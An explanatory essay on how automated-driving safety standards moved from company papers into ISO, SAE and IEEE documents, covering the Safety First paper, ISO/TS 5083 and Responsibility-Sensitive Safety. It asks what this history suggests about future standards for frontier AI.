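# What the history of automated-driving standards predicts about frontier AI standards

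## How standards are made and what kinds of document exist

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or guidance. Standards cover paper sizes, screw threads and the methods carmakers use to check that their brakes will work. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Self-driving cars gave standards bodies early experience with safety-critical software that engineers train on data and cannot fully specify in advance. Between 2017 and 2026, companies and small expert teams wrote safety papers for automated vehicles, standards bodies turned several of those papers into formal documents, and governments then had to decide how far to make them binding. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is at an earlier stage of what may be the same process. Its developers have published frontier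 safety frameworks, company policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. How well the history of car standards predicts that of AI standards depends first on the procedures for making them, since several of the same organisations produce both.

### Who writes standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Companies are not members. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and the two run joint committees in which each country has one vote. National bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards. The experts formally act in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their country, though they may well have employers with a stake in the text.

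Three organisations with American roots publish standards without countries voting on them. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, and its committee members take part as individuals. IEEE is a professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. UL began as a safety-testing laboratory.

In Europe the main bodies are CEN and, for electrical matters, CENELEC. Their members, like ISO's, are national standards bodies. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), members must normally adopt an approved European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO's members may adopt an ISO text but don't have to. The European obligation applies only to the standards bodies, so a company in Europe can still ignore a European Standard unless something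 else requires it to comply.

### From proposal to vote

Countries join an ISO or IEC committee either as participating members ("P-members"), which must vote and contribute, or as observers. Under the current rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve a proposal for a new International Standard, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts to it. A working group then writes a draft. The committee normally circulates the draft for eight to 16 weeks of comment, must respond to every comment, and repeats the round until the chair finds consensus.

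The draft then goes to the enquiry, a 12-week ballot in which every national body may vote, whether or not it sits on the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text goes out for another vote.

To pass either the enquiry or the final ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. Countries that took no part in the drafting can decide a close ballot, because the second condition includes their votes. If 30 P-members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and nobody else votes, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because a third of the votes are against. If 12 countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the 10 negative votes make up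 just under 24 per cent of the total and the draft passes.

ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. This limit excludes preliminary work, which can run for up to 24 months before anyone files a formal proposal. These are the 2026 rules, the first single set for both organisations. The automated-driving documents passed under earlier editions, which may differ in detail.

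"Consensus" has a narrower meaning in these bodies than in ordinary speech. The Directives define it as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and by an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for voting members, uses the same definition and distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which means no negative votes.

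The definition of consensus leaves much to the committee's leadership. The chair and other officers decide, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the committee can reach consensus even if some participants still object. In that case the leadership records the objection and proceeds, and the objectors can appeal.

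CEN follows a similar path, with a public enquiry and then a Formal Vote, but it also takes population into account. Approval requires 55 per cent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all voting countries. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional and temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the Formal Vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so a standard can be published before known objections to its text are answered.

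### The ladder of ISO documents

The Directives allow ISO to publish several kinds of document that rank below an International Standard. The differences matter when someone announces that "ISO has published" something on self-driving cars or AI. In the table, "requirements" are provisions that a user must meet to claim conformity.

| Document | What it may contain | Approval needed | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
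| Technical Report (TR) | Information only: no requirements, recommendations or permissions | Simple majority of P-members voting | First review within five years; renewable without limit |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Requirements allowed; meant for an urgent market need | Simple majority of P-members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Requirements allowed; meant for a subject still in development, or one on which a full standard has failed to win agreement | Two-thirds of P-members voting | First review within five years; renewable without limit |
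| International Standard | Requirements allowed | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all national votes against | First review within five years; renewable without limit |

The letters in a document's number show its type. ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving, is a Technical Specification, while ISO 26262, which has no letters after "ISO", is an International Standard. A Technical Report contains no requirements to comply with. According to ISO, it typically contains survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art.

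Documents ranked below an International Standard are quicker to produce because they skip the enquiry. They need only one eight-week committee ballot, and earlier rounds of comment are often optional. The easiest way to bring in an outside text is as a Publicly Available Specification. A committee can adopt a document that another organisation has already published, the chair alone can open the ballot, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. Two competing specifications may cover the same subject, but neither may conflict with an existing International Standard.

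A committee can turn a Technical Specification into an International Standard, but this takes a two-thirds vote to begin and then the full procedure. A committee can also publish a draft standard as a Technical Specification if the draft fails a ballot or the members cannot settle the technical issues in time. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "Technical Specification" alone whether the subject was immature or the members disagreed.

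### Process standards and outcome standards

Standards also differ in what they require. A process standard prescribes what an organisation must do and document, such as a rule that a restaurant must log its fridge temperatures twice a day. An outcome standard sets a measurable result, such as a limit on the bacteria in a food sample. Neither kind guarantees safe food, because a restaurant with a perfect log can still poison someone and a careless one can pass the laboratory test by luck.

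An outcome standard for self-driving cars might set a maximum rate of fatal crashes per million kilometres. A process standard would require the company to look for hazards, assign someone to each and keep records. Process standards are attractive for new technology because auditors can check the records before a car reaches the road, whereas measuring a crash rate takes a great many kilometres of driving. But whether good procedures lead to a safe product has to be established separately.

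AI already has process standards. For example, the European Standard EN 18286 covers how providers of AI systems should define, run and maintain a quality management system, according to StandICT.eu's summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way to make meeting a standard a legal duty is for a legislator or regulator to name the standard in a rule. But if the standard is later revised, the law may still refer to the old edition.

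The European Union has a softer mechanism, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that translates legal requirements into technical ones, checks the result and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission went further and said that manufacturers who rely on listed standards are automatically deemed compliant. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to prove that they do. The EU's AI Act uses this mechanism, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect of EN 18286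 to 14 October 2026.

Contracts can also make a standard binding, without government regulation. A carmaker may include ISO 26262 in its contract with a chip supplier, and a supplier that doesn't meet the standard is in breach. Insurers and public purchasers can set similar conditions.

A standard may also matter to a company that never adopted it. After an accident, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and the injured party can cite a published standard to show what careful engineers do. A company that followed the standard can cite its compliance in defence. Neither argument is necessarily conclusive. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a duty of care under which human drivers must act prudently even if that means breaking the traffic code to avoid a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, following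 a standard to the letter may not be a full defence.

Courts play a larger role in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls. Wording shared with federal law makes the standards easier to use in court there. ISO defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the federal vehicle safety statute also refers to protecting the public against "unreasonable risk".

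### The vocabulary of automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions. The term comes from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). J3016 also sets out the familiar "levels" of automation, which divide the work of driving between person and machine.

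| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
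| 4, high automation | Drives within set conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe state itself | Nothing, while the system is on |
| 5, full automation | As level 4, wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing, while the system is on |

Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). The "set conditions", such as certain roads, speeds or weather, are called the system's operational design domain.

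The levels do not rank quality or safety, though people often read them that way. An airport shuttle on a fenced track has been level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on how it designed the feature, not how well the feature performs. J3016 imposes no requirements, but SAE International notes that some US states define "autonomous" in law as roughly level 3 and above, so the boundary between levels 2 and 3 already matters legally.

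ISO published the content of J3016 in 2021 as a Publicly Available Specification, so its six-year term ends in 2027. The project page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, from the German national body DIN, lists the successor as a Technical Specification, a higher type of document.

The car standards also refer repeatedly to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and safety cases. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, as when every part works as designed but the car still misreads the scene. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims, with evidence for each, and includes a statement of what remains unknown. D'Agostino and colleagues point out that independent bodies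 evaluate safety cases in the nuclear and maritime industries.

### The AI committees and the four questions

SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development in July 2026. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, writes the standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021, and the same data sheet lists 18 published standards and 35 in development. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts, but the Commission asked for a new quality-management standard because the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act's aims.

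Little of the European standards work so far is aimed at frontier AI. The Commission describes the standards in progress as specific to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based on use, and has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Any forecast about frontier AI standards is therefore partly about documents that do not exist yet. AI safety standards for cars are also not ahead in every respect. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that they lagged behind general AI standards in covering data and a system's whole life cycle.

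The car record can inform four questions about these future documents:

- **Capture:** do the rules come to serve the firms they are meant to govern, at the public's expense? The evidence lies in the texts, compared with the company papers they grew out of, and in the records of who sat on the committees and who voted.
- **Pace:** how long does the work take? The dates of proposals, ballots and publication answer this most directly.
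- **Enforceability:** can anyone compel a company to follow the result? Laws, regulations and the official lists of harmonised standards bear on this.
- **Process against outcome:** does a company that follows the prescribed steps end up with a safe product? For cars, the evidence comes from crash investigations and crash rates. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the kilometre driven, which makes this the hardest of the four to carry across.

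## How an eleven-company paper became an ISO specification

In July 2019 eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a paper on how to design and test cars at levels 3 and 4 (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and FCA (the American arm of Fiat Chrysler) made cars. Aptiv and Continental made vehicle systems, Infineon and Intel made chips, HERE made digital maps, and Baidu was a Chinese internet company. ISO issued a Technical Report on the same subject, ISO/TR 4804, in December 2020 and replaced it with a Technical Specification, ISO/TS 5083, in April 2025. Comparing the three texts is the most direct way to find out how much of a company document an ISO committee keeps.

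Audi's launch press release, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*, described the eleven companies as "the broadest representation across the industry", but every listed author worked for one of them. Regulators and insurers were among the paper's intended readers and appear in its reference list.

Wood and colleagues described their text as a summary of widely known methods and as neither a minimum nor a maximum standard. Each company reserved the right to use whatever standards or processes suited it, and that right overrode any statement in the paper that seemed to conflict with it. Yet in the paper's conclusion, Wood and colleagues said they intended to put the next version forward for international standardisation.

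### What the paper contained

The paper starts from twelve principles, collected mainly from publications by public authorities and consumer associations. They cover, among other things, what a car does when a component fails, how it hands control back to a person, how it behaves towards other road users, what data it records around a crash and how it resists hackers.

Wood and colleagues derived 13 capabilities from the principles. Seven are for normal operation, such as predicting what other road users will do and planning a lawful path. Six must keep working after something has failed. The capabilities lead to 20 design elements, including sensors, maps, a drive planner and a power supply. For example, one principle requires the system to detect when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain. To do that, the car must determine its location (a capability), which it does by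 combining sensors, a map and measurements of its own motion (elements). The authors called the capabilities necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The longest argument in the paper concerns verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether it is safe in actual use, including in situations that nobody wrote a requirement for. The authors listed five difficulties:

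- proving safety statistically when no driver is supervising;
- testing the moments when a person takes over;
- covering situations not yet known in traffic;
- validating many combinations of hardware and software;
- validating components that engineers train on data, which they cannot take apart and test piece by piece.

The paper proposes combining several methods. A developer would simulate traffic, replay recorded sensor data through new software, stage critical situations on a proving ground and drive on open roads. It would also keep monitoring the cars after they were sold. The paper proposes a four-step scale for safety problems found in the field, and at the top step the company disables the function immediately.

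### Two ideas of "safe enough"

The paper's overall goal was a "positive risk balance", which the German government's Ethics Commission had recommended in 2017. The glossary defines this as automated vehicles reducing the remaining risk in traffic, which includes causing fewer crashes on average than the average human driver. Wood and colleagues accepted that a system might do slightly worse than people in some rare situations, provided it did better across all situations combined.

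This is an outcome goal, and it is hard to show that a system meets it. Wood and colleagues put the average distance between fatal crashes at 661 million kilometres on German motorways and 228 million kilometres in the United States. Suppose that such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, as in a Poisson model. ISO 21448 also uses this model in a worked example, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). If D is the average distance between fatal crashes, a system exactly as dangerous as the average driver has a probability of e^(−d/D) of driving d kilometres without one. That probability falls to 5 per cent when d is about three times D. On German motorways, a developer would therefore have to drive about two billion kilometres without a fatal crash to claim, with 95 per cent confidence,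 that its system is safer than the average driver.

For a level 3 motorway system, Wood and colleagues suggested several million kilometres of real driving. That is enough to learn something about ordinary crashes, which they estimated at one per 300,000 kilometres, but very little about deaths. They acknowledged this and proposed adding simulation, field monitoring and "equivalence classes", groups of similar situations in which a few tests stand for the whole group. So the evidence that a system met an outcome goal had to come largely from following a sound process.

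The paper set the safety bar at the average driver, but co-author Michael O'Brien said in HERE's interview *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving* that automated vehicles should be "at least twice as safe" as cars driven by people.

The second idea, avoidance of unreasonable risk, comes from ISO 26262. The paper's glossary adopts ISO's definition of safety and describes unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". It does not specify who decides what those concepts are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the paper leaves the link between its goal and its definition of safety unclear. A developer could achieve one without the other. A fleet that halved road deaths overall while killing more cyclists would have a positive risk balance, but many people would still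 call the risk to cyclists unreasonable. A developer might also remove every unreasonable risk it could identify and still be unable to show that its cars crash less than human drivers do.

### From company paper to Technical Report

The foreword of ISO's Technical Report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), credits only Technical Committee 22, ISO's committee on road vehicles, and does not mention the companies' paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019). The evidence for the connection comes from the companies. Their project's slides from December 2019, which have the same title as the paper, describe a team of 60 specialists that started work in autumn 2018. The slides also record an application to ISO for a Technical Report on 4 September 2019, two months after the paper came out, and a plan to issue the "2nd Publication" as that report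 in 2020.

The tables of contents confirm that the Technical Report drew on the paper. The paper's second chapter and the report's fifth clause have nearly the same heading, on "systematically developing dependability to support safety by design". The five difficulties of validation reappear in the same order, as do the sections on simulation, on testing each element and on field operation. Both introductions open by calling automated driving "one of the key modern technologies", though the companies wrote that it "can" help to reduce crashes and ISO wrote that it "may".

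SAE's *Taxonomy and Definition of Safety Principles for Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2021) also drew on the companies' paper and lists it by name, alongside material from the US Department of Transportation and the RAND research organisation. The Technical Report's committee could have acknowledged the paper too, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn that the report's structure came from eleven firms with products to sell.

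The committee added "cybersecurity" to the title, left out the section on national legal frameworks and appended a 12-page list of proposed standards. It also put avoidance of unreasonable risk beside positive risk balance in the headings. The first difficulty, which in 2019 was about demonstrating "system safety and a positive risk balance", was now about "avoidance of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance". The companies' text now carried ISO's name, but as a Technical Report it was still non-binding.

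### What the Technical Specification changed

The later step is easier to document. According to its foreword, the Technical Specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), replaces ISO/TR 4804 after a technical revision. The main changes listed there include a fully revised scope and added objectives and requirements. The table shows where the companies' material went.

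| Material | 2019 paper | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Chapter 1 | Clause 4 and Annex C | Clause 5 and Annex D |
| Capabilities | Chapter 2 | Clause 5 | "Example solutions" in clause 6 |
| Design elements | Chapter 2 | Clause 5 | "Example solutions" in clause 7 |
| Five difficulties of validation | Chapter 3 | Clause 6 | No heading |
| Field operation | End of chapter 3 | End of clause 6 | Clause 9, with requirements |
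| Neural networks | Appendix B | Annex B | Annex B, widened to AI |
| Safety case | No heading | No heading | Clause 5 |

Much of what the companies wrote about capabilities and elements has thus moved from the main text into examples. The working clauses of the new main text state objectives, then requirements and recommendations. The main text ends on page 38, and eight annexes fill the next 113 pages. ISO labels all of the annexes "informative", which means a company need not follow them to claim conformity.

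The largest conceptual addition is the safety case, which ISO's definition ties to a given driving feature in a given environment. The 2019 paper referred to a "safety argumentation" but gave it no separate section. While the Technical Specification was still a draft, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reported that one of the specification's objectives was to organise the whole approach around a safety case, as the American standard UL 4600 does.

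Duties after the sale have also grown. The 2019 paper covered monitoring, software updates and configuration control. The Technical Specification has a clause on operation, which adds inspection, maintenance, repair and the handling of crashes and incidents. Another new part covers conditions outside the driving system and gives examples about training users, instructing the emergency services and organising a robotaxi service.

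Some definitions became stricter. A "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term usually meant a standstill, but Wood and colleagues deliberately widened it to include driving on with reduced capability. In their motorway example, a car that slowed to 80 kilometres an hour and stayed in its lane met the definition. ISO's 2025 definition requires a "stable, stopped condition", so the same car would no longer qualify.

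The definition of a crash changed in a similar direction. In 2019 it meant an event that led to an unrecoverable loss because of unfavourable external conditions, such as human error. The Technical Report kept most of that wording. The Technical Specification counts any observable contact between the automated vehicle and another party or object as a crash, and does not mention a cause. A company will find it harder to dispute whether contact occurred than whether a condition was external. Both changes suggest that the committee did more than copy the industry's text.

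### No number to meet

The Technical Specification gives makers a great deal of freedom to decide how safe a car must be. Its clause on "defining the risk acceptance criteria" has requirements and recommendations, followed by five example solutions, including "quantitative risk balance" and "a quantitative risk acceptance criterion". All five begin on a single page, so they can be little more than pointers to the 25-page annex of examples on safety strategy. A maker has to define its criteria but, judging by this layout, can choose the figure itself.

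Positive risk balance, the only outcome goal in the original paper, has also become less prominent and is now optional for makers. The companies placed it above everything else in their paper, and the Technical Report included it in its introduction and headings. The phrase does not appear in the contents of the Technical Specification, where the closest item is an optional example.

Betschinske and colleagues describe ISO 21448's worked example for automatic emergency braking, in which the maker must show that unneeded braking will not happen more often than people cause rear-end collisions. The maker calculates the target, B = M/A, by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year (M) by the number of such collisions (A), and may then apply a safety factor to make it stricter. The maker can change the target by choosing different statistics or a different factor. For fatal crashes,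 using the German motorway figure instead of the American one changes the target almost threefold.

The companies may have wanted this outcome. They had reserved their freedom in 2019, and HERE's O'Brien said the group meant to avoid prescribing how its ambitions should translate into systems. But national delegations may also have been unable to agree on one figure because their own drivers crash at such different rates. Or no figure may have been defensible, since Betschinske and colleagues found no widely accepted agreement on how much testing is needed. Comparing the texts shows what the specification inherited from the paper, but establishing motive would require drafts, comments and ballot records.

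Even inherited wording is hard for outsiders to trace line by line, because ISO sells the full texts. The Swedish standards body priced the Technical Report, ISO's shorter document, at 2,819 kronor. Sellers provide the table of contents, the foreword and some of the definitions for free, and ISO's licence restricts copying of the rest. Most comparisons of wording therefore depend on the sentences researchers happen to quote.

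In 2019 Wood and colleagues wrote that for level 3 systems "at least a similar amount of real-world test driving" as for current level 2 systems seemed appropriate. The draft of the Technical Specification, as quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2019 paper, has almost the same sentence without "at least". The change turned a minimum into a rough equivalence, although a level 2 car has a person supervising it throughout and a level 3 car does not. The sentence was on page 146 of the draft, so if the page numbers held, it is now in an informative annex, which is not binding. The words may have been dropped in a negotiation, or an editor may simply have preferred a shorter sentence.

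### The exemption for existing systems

A clause in the scope of the Technical Specification more obviously benefits established firms. It exempts any automated driving system, or related element, that was "in operation, or under development, prior to the publication of this document". The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, has the same clause.

In 2019 Wood and colleagues described level 3 and level 4 systems as still under development. The ISO document grew out of the eleven companies' own paper, yet it exempts any of those systems that they had already put on the road or were still developing in April 2025. It covers systems that a newcomer starts developing afterwards. The clause sets no end date for the exemption and no test for when an updated system counts as a new one, so a company that keeps revising the same software could argue for years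 that development began before publication.

Such a clause makes practical sense because a document that tells engineers how to specify, design and test a system is hard to apply to one they have already designed. ISO 26262 has a similar exemption. The clause also helps all existing developers equally, including firms that did not co-write the 2019 paper, such as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It is therefore fairly good evidence that standards of this kind protect incumbents, but only weak evidence of a favour to the paper's authors.

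As long as the Technical Specification is voluntary, an exempt company loses nothing by ignoring it and may still choose to follow it. The exemption starts to matter if the document becomes the measure of careful engineering under a contract, in court or for a regulator, because the company can then reply that the document's own terms exempt it.

A second gap affects testing on public roads. According to a note to the scope, the document does not cover safety during development, which includes verification and validation, so it sets no requirements for protecting other road users while a company tests an unfinished system. Wood and colleagues had at least sketched a sequence for such trials, from simulation to a proving ground with safety drivers and only then to open roads.

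Both provisions would work differently for frontier AI. Developers replace their models much faster than carmakers replace cars, so an exemption for existing systems could lapse within a year or two. It could also last indefinitely if developers could call each new model a revision of the last. A standard that left out the development period would not cover whatever a model does inside the company before release.

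### Still a Technical Specification

Industry accounts tend to call ISO/TS 5083 a standard, although it is a technical specification, which ranks lower. In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, David Ward called it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems and saw in it an emerging global consensus. Ward heads functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, an engineering consultancy that led the British delegation in the working group. The firm sells a one-day course on the document, as well as safety-case reviews and independent audits. Consultancies, like carmakers, therefore have a commercial interest in what the text requires. They gain from requirements that clients need help to meet, which may conflict with carmakers' wish for freedom.

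Ward's description is fair in that the document contains requirements. But its status as a Technical Specification doesn't show whether ISO's members would agree on a full standard. On 1 December 2025, seven months after publication, ISO's catalogue entry for the document moved to the stage "International Standard to be revised". The stage name doesn't mean that ISO has promoted the document, and ISO had given the Technical Report the same stage code in 2022. The revision could lead to a second Technical Specification or an attempt at an International Standard.

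## How a safety formula and a safety-case checklist became standards

The eleven companies wrote mostly general advice, and ISO's committee could add requirements to it without deciding how safe a car must be. IEEE and UL started from more specific material. IEEE began with an equation from Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes driver-assistance technology. UL worked with a safety engineer on a long list of questions that a developer must answer. The equation had been greatly weakened by the time IEEE published its standard, but UL's list still served its original purpose. Neither standard contains a number for how safe a car must be.

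### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted to prove mathematically that a car makes safe decisions. They thought test driving was a hopeless way to show this. They estimated that it would take some 30 billion miles to confirm that a car was a thousand times safer than a human driver, the level of safety the public would probably expect, and the developer would have to start over after changing even one line of the planning software. Simulation didn't help much either, because someone would first have to prove that simulated drivers react to new software as real ones would.

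Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. It has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They do not guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it.

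For the first rule, the authors imagined a bad but plausible sequence. The front car brakes hard, the rear car speeds up until it reacts, and then it brakes less hard than the front car. The smallest safe gap between them is:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

- v is the rear car's speed.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car accelerates during that time.
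- b is the least braking the rear car then applies.
- w is the front car's speed.
- c is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the minimum gap because the front car also moves forward while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

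Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before reacting, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, 22 metres is enough.

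The assumption about how hard the front car brakes also matters. Under German rules, developers may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE's (2022) overview of the later standard. The table adds that value and the extreme case of a front car that stops instantly.

| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
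|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 45 m | 65 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22 m | 27 m | 47 m |

So the assumed values, not the formula, determine how cautious the car is and how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is five metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 40-metre gaps and about 2,700 with 22-metre gaps. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer the shorter gap, and other road users also have reason to prefer it, up to a point.

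Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a rear car never hits the front car if it brakes as prescribed whenever the gap becomes too short. They extended the argument to other manoeuvres and concluded that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules. But the proof depends on its assumptions, including that the front car never brakes harder than c. If it does, the rear car may hit it. Setting c very high makes this unlikely, but the rear car must then treat everything ahead almost as a stationary obstacle, which stops traffic from flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and argued that regulation should set the values.

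### What IEEE announced and what it published

Intel's press release *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (December 2019) announced a new standards project, IEEE 2846, chaired by Intel's Jack Weast. The standard would establish a mathematical model of a car's decision-making that engineers could verify by proof and local governments could adjust, along with a test method and tools for assessing whether a vehicle conformed. Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point.

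Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* listed Baidu, the parts supplier Valeo and China's transport ministry as existing followers of RSS. The ministry planned to base a safety standard on it. RSS also had a rival in Safety Force Field, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the 2017 paper, had accused Nvidia of copying RSS. An IEEE standard built on RSS would have given Mobileye's approach an official status that Nvidia's lacked.

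The aim had changed by the middle of 2020. A status report by IEEE (2020) for March to June describes a standard that would specify a minimum set of assumptions, identify ways to verify conformance and define one example model. The group had rewritten its formal project request and was surveying RSS, Safety Force Field and a third approach called Rulebook for common features. Weast (2020), in *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, gave a technical reason for focusing on assumptions. Measures of safe driving, such as whether a car keeps its minimum distance, depend on what the car assumes about others, so industry and government have to agree on those assumptions. In early 2021, Weast urged the American regulator to build on the IEEE work in a Nextgov opinion article, *Autonomous Vehicle Standards Don’t Have to Reinvent the Wheel* (2021), which described RSS as something the group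 had "considered" alongside other contributions.

IEEE (2022) published the standard that April. The table compares its contents with the earlier plans.

| | Announced in December 2019 | Planned in mid-2020 | Published in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | A formal model of driving decisions | A minimum set of assumptions | A minimum set of assumptions |
| Checking | A test method and tools to assess a vehicle's conformance | Methods to verify conformance | Non-binding methods to help check that a model considers the assumptions |
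| Place of RSS | Starting point | One of several models under study | No required model |

The assumptions concern how other road users may reasonably be expected to move in common situations, such as following a car, passing a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each situation, the standard lists the quantities a developer must consider. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. IEEE's overview gives this maximum as a symbol, without a figure, so IEEE 2846 sets no values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

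In Mobileye's formula, the speeds v and w are measured, so a developer has four settings to choose. For the car-following case, IEEE 2846 covers only one of them, c, the front car's maximum braking. The other three describe the automated car itself, whose behaviour the standard does not prescribe. They include b, the automated car's own braking, which changed the gap from 40 metres to 22 in the example.

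A developer is not entirely free to choose c, because the standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". An assessor could cite that definition against a developer who assumed that cars ahead never brake harder than 5 m/s². But the definition sets no minimum rate. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², assuming a maximum of 5 m/s² for the car ahead instead of 10 m/s² shortens the required gap from 45 metres to 25.

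Researchers who wanted numerical limits had to find their own. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and took the highest value observed for each type of road user as the limit. For cars travelling alongside, the highest sideways speed was 0.31 metres per second. For cyclists it was zero, but this came from only 73 encounters, too few to show that cyclists never swerve. A developer could follow the standard's steps carefully and still adopt an unsafe assumption if there were too little data.

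The standard also excludes errors of perception and prediction, according to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*. Such errors can matter as much as the assumptions. If the sensors in the 40-metre example report that the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it is travelling at 18, the correct gap is 45 metres and the following car is almost five metres too close. The scope statement adds that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. The standard also drops the mutual guarantee that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had offered. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that two vehicles can both conform to IEEE 2846 and still be unsafe when they meet. It also notes that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity, although Intel had announced one.

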